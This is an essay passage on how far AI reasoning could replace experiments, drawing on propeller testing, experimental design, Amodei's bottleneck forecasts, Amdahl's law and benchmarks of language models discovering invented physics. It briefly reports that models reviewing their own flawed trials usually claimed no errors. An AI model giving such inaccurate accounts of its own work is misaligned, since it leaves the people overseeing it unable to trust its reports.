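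*The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 propellers in a small wind tunnel at Stanford between 1916 and 1926, under a $4,000 government contract. They made families of propellers that differed in blade twist and other features of shape, and tested them at different air speeds and rotation speeds. Vincenti calls this method parameter variation. Engineers change the quantities that might matter step by step and record how well the device works, whether or not they can explain the results. Aircraft designers used Durand and Lesley's catalogue for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes.

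Theory can eliminate many tests even when it doesn't provide a full solution. If friction and the compression of the air make little difference, a propeller's efficiency for a given blade shape depends on the air speed V, the rotation rate n and the diameter D only through the ratio V/(nD). A one-metre model turning 30 times a second in a 24-metre-a-second wind has a ratio of 0.8, as does a three-metre propeller turning 20 times a second at 48 metres a second. Instead of testing ten values of each quantity, or 1,000 combinations, engineers can test ten values of the ratio. A theory-only model could work this out at once, but it would still need tests to find out how each blade shape performed.

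Durand and Lesley also compared their models with similar propellers in flight. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, treats such checks as a normal part of engineering, because designers need to know how far they can trust a theory. How far they can trust it may vary from one aeroplane to another. In 1928 American government engineers found that a new engine cover, cowling No. 10, greatly reduced drag in the wind tunnel. NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* explains that it worked very well on two aircraft, a Curtiss and a Lockheed, but would have done much worse on a Stinson.

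Durand and Lesley's work shows that knowing the laws of physics was not enough for the engineers of 1916. Powerful computers can now calculate much of what the two had to measure, so it remains unclear how much testing an AI with far more computing power would need.

### How few trials would be enough

The best reply to these arguments is that trials are necessary, but a better reasoner would need far fewer of them. Statisticians have already shown that careful planning can save many trials.

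Suppose the smiths have ten choices, each with two options. They can roast the ore or leave it raw, use coarse or fine charcoal, add limestone or leave it out, and so on. Trying every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smelts, or nearly three years at one a day.

It is much quicker to run one standard smelt and ten others that each change one thing. But each comparison then depends on only two smelts. If the results of identical smelts vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.4σ, which is enough to hide a modest improvement.

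In 1946 the statisticians Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a better plan that needs only 12 smelts. Each option appears in six of them, and for any two choices, each of the four combinations of options appears in three. To judge limestone, the smiths compare the average of the six smelts that had it with the average of the six that did not. The options for the other nine choices appear equally often in both groups, so the smiths can use every smelt in all ten comparisons. The standard error is √(σ²/6 + σ²/6), or about 0.58σ. Changing one thing at a time would take 66 smelts to reach the same precision, with each of the 11 smelts run six times.

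The drawback appears when the choices affect one another, as the cowling and the aeroplane did. Suppose limestone and a second pair of bellows together raise the yield by 12 points, but neither has any effect alone. The smiths will correctly find that each raises the yield by 6 points on average. But they will also find an effect of 2 points, up or down, for each of the other eight choices, even if none of them matters. If roasting the ore really adds 2 points, the false effect could cancel it out. Statisticians call the average effect of a single choice a main effect and the effect of a combination an interaction, and they say that this plan confounds the two.

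Twelve more smelts with every option reversed would cancel these false effects. To measure all 45 interactions between pairs as well, the smiths would need at least 56 smelts, because there would be 56 unknowns: the average yield, ten main effects and 45 interactions.

An AI that knew chemistry could do more with the first 12 smelts. It would expect limestone to carry off impurities only in a hot enough furnace, so it would suspect that the limestone's effect depended on the bellows. It would notice that this interaction explained all eight small effects, and ask for a few more smelts to check. It might also know from physics that most of the choices could not matter. If only three were left, eight smelts would cover every combination.

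The minimum number of smelts depends on how much the AI doesn't know. If the right option for each of the ten choices is as uncertain as a coin toss, the AI lacks ten bits of information. A pass-or-fail test of the iron supplies at most one bit, so the smiths need at least ten smelts on average. If they can tell 16 different results apart, each smelt can supply up to four bits, and three smelts might be enough.

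Suppose instead that the AI is 99 per cent sure of each of the ten choices. A single smelt using its preferred options would have about a 90 per cent chance of working, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. Ruthenis's success at the first attempt is therefore quite possible for a furnace. But much of a text-trained model's confidence would come from smelts that people had already run and written about.

The AI can skip trials entirely only if it already knows everything that affects the result, or has a recipe that works whatever the unknown values are. Lining the furnace with lime-rich material and adding more lime to the melt comes close to such a recipe for phosphorus, because it removes phosphorus whether the ore contains a lot or a little. Otherwise, for each independent unknown that matters, the AI needs at least one measurement that depends on it, although one smelt can provide several measurements.

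A rocket involves many more choices than a furnace. If an AI had to get 1,000 independent choices right and was 99 per cent sure of each, its first rocket would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of working. For a 90 per cent chance, it would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure of each choice. Engineers usually reach that level of confidence by testing the parts separately first.

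## The view that progress would speed up, but only at the pace of laboratories and factories

On the middle view, better reasoning would make many experiments unnecessary, but many others would still be needed. Progress would be very fast, but still limited by the time it takes to grow cells and build factories.

The best-known version of this view is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can order materials, direct people and control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei's forecast assumes the AI starts with today's industry, so it doesn't cover the villagers, who have no laboratories for an AI to direct.

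### What more intelligence is worth

In economics, a "marginal return" is the extra output from adding a little more of one thing while everything else stays the same. An air force with 100 planes and 80 pilots gains by hiring pilots, but once it has 100 pilots, it gains nothing from another until it buys more planes. Amodei applies the idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

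Amodei lists five limits. The first is the speed of the outside world. Bacteria can take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take decades. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. The second limit is missing data. Like Kelly, Amodei gives the example of particle physicists who need a collider, though he adds that superintelligent physicists might get a bigger one built sooner. Third, complexity and chaos limit how far ahead any mind can predict. Fourth, laws, habits and governments slow progress, and Amodei thinks they have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth limit is physics, since nothing travels faster than light and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

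Most of these limits would also apply in the village. A smelt takes a day however clever the adviser is, and the elders may want to keep the charcoal for the winter.

Amodei treats only the laws of physics as a permanent limit. He expects the other limits to slow AI down a lot at first, and less as it finds ways around them. For example, an AI might find a test on cells in a dish that replaces a test on live animals, or help reform the rules for clinical trials.

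### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei, who used to work in biology, estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as CRISPR, a gene-editing method that biologists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

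He has several reasons for thinking that a lack of cleverness holds these discoveries back. The same few researchers often make more than one of them, small and neglected projects often succeed, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

The example is weaker than it looks. In 1987 biologists had noticed only some odd repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA. They did not show until 2007 that such sequences help bacteria resist viruses, and the editing method of 2012 required further laboratory work to learn how the system finds and cuts DNA. A better reasoner might have guessed the purpose of the repeats much sooner, but someone would still have had to test it. AI may since have made a similar discovery. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI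 could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. These positions are consistent if each experiment takes a fixed amount of time. A line of research that needs 20 three-month experiments in a row would take five years, however many laboratories there are. A thousand laboratories could finish a thousand such lines in that time, but after one year each line would be only four experiments in.

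An AI could speed up some clinical trials, but not all, by finding stronger drugs. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. To detect an average difference d between two groups of patients who vary with a standard deviation of σ, researchers typically need about 16σ²/d² patients in each group. That is 1,600 patients per group if the drug improves the average by a tenth of σ, but only 64 if it improves it by half of σ. Stronger drugs would therefore need smaller trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in about two. But even a strong effect can take a long time to appear. Researchers testing a drug against ageing have to wait for people to age, unless they find something they can measure early that reliably predicts the outcome.

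In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, extended the forecast from biology to technology in general, arguing that AI could bring about a century of progress in a decade. They reasoned that the amount of research done by AI is growing far faster than the number of human researchers, so total research effort would rise sharply once AI did a large share of it. Their argument is mainly about the supply of thinking, and how much progress follows depends on how much of research is thinking.

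In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90 per cent confident of having his "country of geniuses" within ten years, and that his hunch was one to three years. He added that companies would still have to manufacture each cure and regulators approve it. COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, he said, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio some 50 years after getting a vaccine. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that such an AI was likely if current trends in AI continued for another year or two.

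By the autumn, the forecast had become a little bolder. In 2024, Amodei had counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI and had thought that some rare cancers might persist. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In November, he predicted an end to cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). He made that prediction in a video for potential buyers of Anthropic's shares, so he had a financial reason to sound optimistic. In the September essay, he also asked companies to slow AI development for safety, which would delay the benefits.

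### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a research project, just as a faster ride in Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip didn't shorten the hour in the shop. Suppose researchers need 40 weeks to find a new alloy, 24 for thinking and 16 for laboratory work. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about four hours, but the laboratory work would still take 16 weeks, so the whole project would run only 2.5 times faster.

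Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If thinking takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project runs 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking can't raise this above 1/(1 − p). The share therefore often matters more than the speed:

| Share of time that goes on thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
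|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |

To make the alloy project ten times faster, the AI would have to finish it in four weeks, so the laboratory work alone would have to shrink from 16 weeks to less than four.

Amodei told Patel in February that AI was writing 90 per cent of the lines of code at Anthropic, but he put the total speed-up from AI coding tools at only 15 to 20 per cent. If AI had made writing those lines instant and changed nothing else, a speed-up of that size would mean that writing them had previously taken only about 13 to 17 per cent of working time.

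People who expect faster progress reply that these shares are not fixed. The 16 weeks of laboratory work might consist of eight two-week rounds, with researchers using the results of each round to plan the next. If an AI chose its tests so well that it needed only three rounds, the project would take about six weeks and run almost seven times faster. With two rounds, it would run almost ten times faster.

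The AI could also save time by running tests side by side. Instead of waiting for a result, it could start every test it might want to do next. If each test has four possible results and each result calls for a different follow-up, doing two rounds at once takes five tests instead of two, and doing all eight rounds at once takes 21,845 instead of eight. The AI would soon need an enormous amount of equipment, which somebody has to build. Good predictions would help, because the AI could leave out follow-ups to results it thought unlikely.

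Anthropic's experience since February gives the reply some support. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. This is a different measure from Amodei's estimate, but it suggests that a bottleneck can ease within months. Software is a favourable case, though, because it can be tested quickly.

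Even when an AI removes one slow step, the steps it can't remove set the pace. Economists can express the disagreement as one number. Let T be the amount of thinking and L the amount of laboratory work, with both equal to 1 today, and let output be

(0.6 × T^ρ + 0.4 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how easily thinking can replace laboratory work. If ρ is −1, the formula becomes 1/(0.6/T + 0.4/L), which is Amdahl's law again, and a thousand times more thinking gives 2.5 times the output. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches T^0.6 × L^0.4, and the same increase in thinking gives 63 times the output. However much thinking is available, output has a ceiling when ρ is below zero but not when ρ is zero or above.

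Nobody knows the right value for such large increases, because no field has ever had a thousand times more thinking with the same laboratories. The value probably also varies a great deal between fields, since progress in mathematics depends mostly on thought, but thought can't do much to replace a ten-year study of ageing.

### Institutions and water pipes

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that a shortage of intelligence is what holds economies back. He points out that humanity already has more brainpower than ever before. He accepts that AI could raise productivity a lot, but not that it could make rich economies grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year.

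Fukuyama's best example is clean drinking water. Engineers know how to build a good municipal water system, but many poor cities don't have one. Residents don't want to pay higher charges, water workers fear losing their jobs, and shopkeepers don't want anyone digging up the street. In some places, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all this and still be unable to overcome it. That goes too far, since an AI might design a cheap household filter that avoided most of these conflicts, but he is right that a better plan for the pipes would change little.

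Fukuyama's other arguments are less convincing. At 10 per cent a year, an economy grows about 17 times larger in 30 years, and he expects that China, America and Europe would soon run out of land, water and energy. This assumes that people would keep using resources in much the same way, but an AI might find better ways of using them. He also claims that no superintelligence could ever simulate material objects well enough to replace trial and error. Engineers already use simulations in place of some prototypes, so his claim can be true of some products at most.

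Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to set the pace, but they think AI could transform society. They criticise forecasts of a compressed century, including Amodei's, for often ignoring organisational, regulatory and social obstacles. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who lists such obstacles in his essay and discusses clinical trials at some length. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention where mistakes are dangerous.

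Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who point to a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they want researchers to ask what prevents more testing by computer and how regulators could work differently. This type of bottleneck is a rule or habit that people can decide to change, unlike a biological limit such as how fast bacteria grow.

According to cpwalker, Amodei's list of limits leaves out how scientists share knowledge and choose their questions. In a study cpwalker cites, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent. AI seems to draw researchers towards questions with plenty of data. If so, a tenfold increase in papers could bring much less than a tenfold increase in progress.

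### The forecasts of November 2026

While these critics were pointing to bottlenecks, Dwarkesh Patel became much more optimistic about how fast AI would progress. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

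Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 an AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is similar because researchers can measure success directly, for example by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He also reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have been invented two years earlier. Amodei argues that CRISPR could also have been invented earlier, but researchers can test a new model design on computers without waiting for cells to grow.

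In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to repeat the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 within a year. He concedes that GPT-6 still can't replace his video editor.

These forecasts are mostly about when a very capable AI will arrive, and Amodei's original forecast counts from that arrival. A reader could accept both and expect superintelligence in 2030 and a century's worth of progress in biology by 2035 to 2040. Patel's argument gives no reason to think animal experiments will take less time.

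Ege Erdil, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI itself will improve so quickly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree about whether AIs could keep making themselves much better with a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data from the outside world. Erdil thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance of this happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. If testing each new idea requires a large training run, computing power limits AI research much as laboratory work limits the search for an alloy.

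Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Erdil predicts AIs that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

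## How much physics can be found from little data

To check Yudkowsky's claim about the webcam and the falling apple, titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, worked through what the frames would contain and concluded that they could not lead even to Newton's theory of gravity.

An AI advising the villagers would not need to repeat this feat, because it would already know the laws that a rocket depends on. The claim still matters because it is the boldest example of what a great mind could learn from a few observations. If such a mind could work out the structure of space and time from three frames of an apple, it might well work out everything about the ore from one broken bar of iron.

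### What a falling apple can show

titotal grants that the first few frames would tell an AI a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift further than points near its edge, and the AI could infer that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that the apple is speeding up. After that, each frame adds less. Once the AI is nearly sure that the acceleration is constant, frame 2,001 tells it almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not.

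Newton's theory also makes a claim that nobody can see in the video, which is that all objects attract each other. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

G × m² / d² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, so each apple moves a little over a nanometre in ten seconds. If the webcam's 640 pixels span a metre, that is less than a millionth of a pixel. titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too low. In empty space the apples would meet after a little more than a day, not the five days given in the post. The webcam would not detect the attraction in either case.

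More footage would not help much. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, roughly seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. If the gusts were random, their average effect would shrink with the square root of the number of videos, and the AI would need more than 10¹⁹ videos to reduce it to the size of that attraction. Even then the AI could be wrong, because two apples side by side alter the flow of air between them and might drift together slightly every time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he used lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a rod hanging from a thin wire and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

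Several other explanations fit the video just as well. The ground might pull equally on everything, apples might carry some unseen charge, objects might speed up unless something stops them, or the camera might be on a spaceship accelerating upwards. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre 6,400 kilometres away. An AI that guessed this would still not know how the pull depends on distance. Over a one-metre fall, an inverse-square pull grows by about 3 parts in 10 million, and an inverse-cube pull by about 5. titotal also admits that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by two programs that don't contain Newton's law of gravity.

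General relativity would be even harder to detect. At the Earth's surface, it changes Newton's predictions by less than one part in a billion (roughly GM/(Rc²), where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius and c is the speed of light). Astronomers needed generations of telescope records to notice the first sign of it, in the orbit of Mercury. The planet's closest point to the Sun moves round by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain (titotal gives 38). Einstein's theory predicts an extra shift per orbit of 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)), where M is now the Sun's mass, a is half the orbit's longest diameter and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this is about a tenth of an arcsecond, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits it completes in a century.

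Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he claimed only that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity. It could work through all the simple theories, calculate what each implies for a falling object and keep those that fit. The spaceship would even give it a start, since Einstein began from the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same. This is possible in principle, but the AI would then consider general relativity mainly because the theory is simple, and the apple would have contributed very little.

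Simplicity is also a weak guide here. Solomonoff induction compares programs that predict the pixels, so each program must describe much more than the laws of physics. It must also include rules linking those laws to the picture, which specify that there is a camera, a planet and an apple of a certain shape. Suppose the laws take 8,000 bits and these linking rules take a megabyte, or 8 million bits. A rival theory with laws ten times as long would still have the shorter program if its linking rules were 1 per cent shorter, so the AI might prefer the wrong laws.

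Nobody knows how long the linking rules are. Their length would matter less with a longer and more varied video, because the program contains them once and uses them for every frame. An ideal reasoner with a gigabyte of video that included the night sky might well work out the ordinary laws of motion. To choose Einstein's theory over Newton's on the evidence, it would still need to see something for which the two theories predict measurably different behavior.

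### Accurate predictions from the wrong laws

Existing AI systems can have far more data than the webcam AI and still fail to learn the law behind that data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

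Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses, but he did not know what force produced them. To test whether their model represented orbits using Newton's law of gravity, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet from a small number of correct examples. If it did, a few examples should have been enough, because the force follows from the masses and the distance: F = Gm₁m₂/r². Light and heavy planets follow the same path, so an orbit does not reveal the planet's mass. The researchers therefore included two correct force values from each test system.

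The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best matched the model's answers. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they replaced the model with a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

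Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a model can predict orbits without representing forces. Models that had learned to produce legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The models had kept as much information about the board as their task required.

The researchers also gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the paths of five planets. They supplied 10 of the 450 force values for each, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the training data of all three models certainly included Newton's law. The test was very small, and the models are now well out of date.

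*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows how to repair the orbit model. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model had to learn which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training.

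The model now predicted orbits well, but it still worked more like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, than like Newton, who explained them with forces. From its internal activity, the researchers could read off the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but the forces less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9.

Their last change was to show the model only the two most recent positions instead of a hundred. In Newton's physics, two are enough. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a is its acceleration, the next position after a short interval Δt is approximately

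r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)².

Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the model had to use another method. The R² for the forces rose to about 0.999.

An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to represent Newton's forces if its designers make the right assumption. But Liu and colleagues gave the model two positions because they already knew Newton's laws, and they knew to look for force. Models given more positions predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately, so if the researchers had chosen the design by accuracy alone, they would have ended up with a model that represented ellipses instead of forces.

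### Language models with no modern knowledge

Nobody can test whether a normal language model would have discovered relativity, because the model has already read about it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test that avoids this problem, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed early in 2026. Developers would give an AI everything people knew before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

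The test requires a *vintage language model*, one trained only on text from before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest one they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose 1931 as the cutoff because American copyright had expired on earlier works.

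talkie is too modern for Hassabis's test, since physicists had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by the end of 1930. Machina Mirabilis, a vintage model trained on text from before 1900, would be a more suitable candidate. With talkie, researchers could instead look for later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 design for a universal computing machine or Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers.

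talkie's makers have begun with something easier. They showed a series of vintage models some short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, and larger models did slightly better. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is a long way from general relativity, but it does suggest that the model had some grasp of what it means to reverse a procedure.

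Size is one obstacle to a fair test. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie had, and nobody expects even those to invent a theory of gravity. If a small vintage model failed, researchers would learn little about what a large one could do. Much of the old text is also in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw computer scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They expect to collect more than a trillion tokens, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

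Leaks from later years are a more awkward problem. Some old books have modern introductions, and libraries get some dates wrong. Despite filtering, talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into the text. Part of talkie's conversation training also relied on modern Claude models to grade its answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists. In a test like Hassabis's, a single stray footnote about curved space could spoil the result. The people running the test would also have to avoid giving hints, which is difficult when they know the answer.

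### Tests with invented laws of physics

Researchers can avoid these problems by testing modern models on invented physics. Zhang made up worlds with unfamiliar laws, described them in everyday language and asked models to work out the rules. In the first world, a steady push produces a steady speed, rather than a steady acceleration as in ours. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and flames rise because they belong in the sky. In the third, called Decay World, everything measurable about an isolated system shrinks by 1 per cent a second, including the swing of a pendulum, the heat of a cup and the size of an orbit.

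Each model received 10 to 12 observations. It had to find the rules, restate them precisely and use them to predict new situations, without using words such as "force" or "energy". It passed only if it succeeded at every step. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to form a tidy system without repetition.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push gives speed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
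| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

These scores somewhat understate how well the models did. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials, but failed three of them because its rules were badly organised. Without the requirement that rules be well organised, the total would have been 9 of 15. In the Aristotelian world, Claude lost marks in one trial for mentioning the modern view of falling feathers, even though it did so only to say it would not use that view, so the scoring tested staying in character as much as finding laws.

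The failures in Decay World are more informative about physics. The models made 60 numerical predictions, all in the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model had gone back to ordinary physics and assumed that energy was what decayed. For example, the energy of a weight bouncing on a spring depends on the square of how far it swings. If the energy fell by 1 per cent a second, a 10-centimetre swing would still be about 6 centimetres after 100 seconds. In Decay World it is 3.7 centimetres. When the models reviewed their own trials that contained an error, they also reported none at least two-thirds of the time.

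A physicist would normally run an experiment to choose between decaying energy and a decaying swing, but Zhang's models could not. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) let models run their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces between particles. A model could release test particles anywhere, observe their slightly blurred paths and revise its theory over several rounds. At the end, it had to explain the law in words and write a program that predicted the paths of new particles.

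The best of 11 models passed about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where something was hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle or an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations, which fits what Vafa and colleagues found with orbits. When Wiemann and colleagues replaced the models' chosen experiments with random ones, the openly available models did about as well as before, so their own choices had helped little. This somewhat supports Sourbut's view that good taste in experiments is hard to acquire.

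Noticing something odd seems harder than explaining it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put 12 newer models in a simulated room with balls and boxes. The researchers altered one law of physics in 14 of the room's 15 versions. They did not tell the models this or ask them to find anything. The models could push, throw and lift the objects, and build instruments.

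GPT-6-Astra identified the altered law and supported it with proper experiments in 16.7 per cent of its runs. The other 11 models never did both. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law just as often, but never had evidence for its whole report. GPT-6-Astra's reports almost always matched its evidence, but most described only part of the law. For instance, it might show that two red balls attracted each other without checking whether the attraction depended on distance.

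At its best, GPT-6-Astra experimented very well. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided. They might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the other colour. The model then collided two red balls. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red. This one test settled which of the two theories was right, so it gave the model one bit of information if it had thought them equally likely.

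When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6 per cent. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no difference, since it usually stopped after about 40. Removing its ability to build instruments cut its success rate from 16.7 to 4.8 per cent. Because the model stopped early and found more when told to look, it has more ability than it uses, so better training might raise these scores quickly.

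### Whether language models can make Einstein's leap

In the invented worlds, the observations contradict ordinary physics from the start. Einstein had no such obvious contradiction when he began thinking about gravity. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't make discoveries like Einstein's.

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out the consequences of a rule, and induction finds a rule that fits many cases. Abduction starts from a surprising fact and invents an explanation for it. According to Zahavy, language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but they cannot perform the abduction that supplies a new theory's basic assumptions.

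General relativity is his main example. In 1907, Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement. Experiments had confirmed the match between weight and inertia to about one part in a billion. The one known exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none left to reduce, and adding a planet would have been a much smaller change than revising its theory of space and time.

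Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Everything the physicist drops falls to the floor at the same rate, as it would under gravity. Einstein concluded that the two situations were physically the same. Zahavy thinks Einstein could do this because he knew what falling and being pushed feel like, and that no model can learn this from text. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds where they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable, and see what happens.

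Yudkowsky also thinks Einstein did not need new measurements. But he credits good reasoning from known laws, while Zahavy credits an ability he thinks language models lack.

Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly have done the rest of the work. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the correct equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. This error in calculation delayed Einstein by two years, and an AI that could check the calculation might have saved him most of that time.

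Several critics deny that a body is necessary, and *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two of their replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different route, starting from special relativity and quantum theory, supposing that a particle of a certain type carries gravity, and deriving most of the rest. Physicists developed the quantum theory he used only from the late 1920s, so a model with the knowledge of 1911 could not have followed him exactly. But his route shows that it is possible to arrive at the theory without imagining falling. Farmer argues that people can sometimes recognise from a diagram that two things are the same, and that Einstein's insight about gravity and acceleration may have been of this kind.

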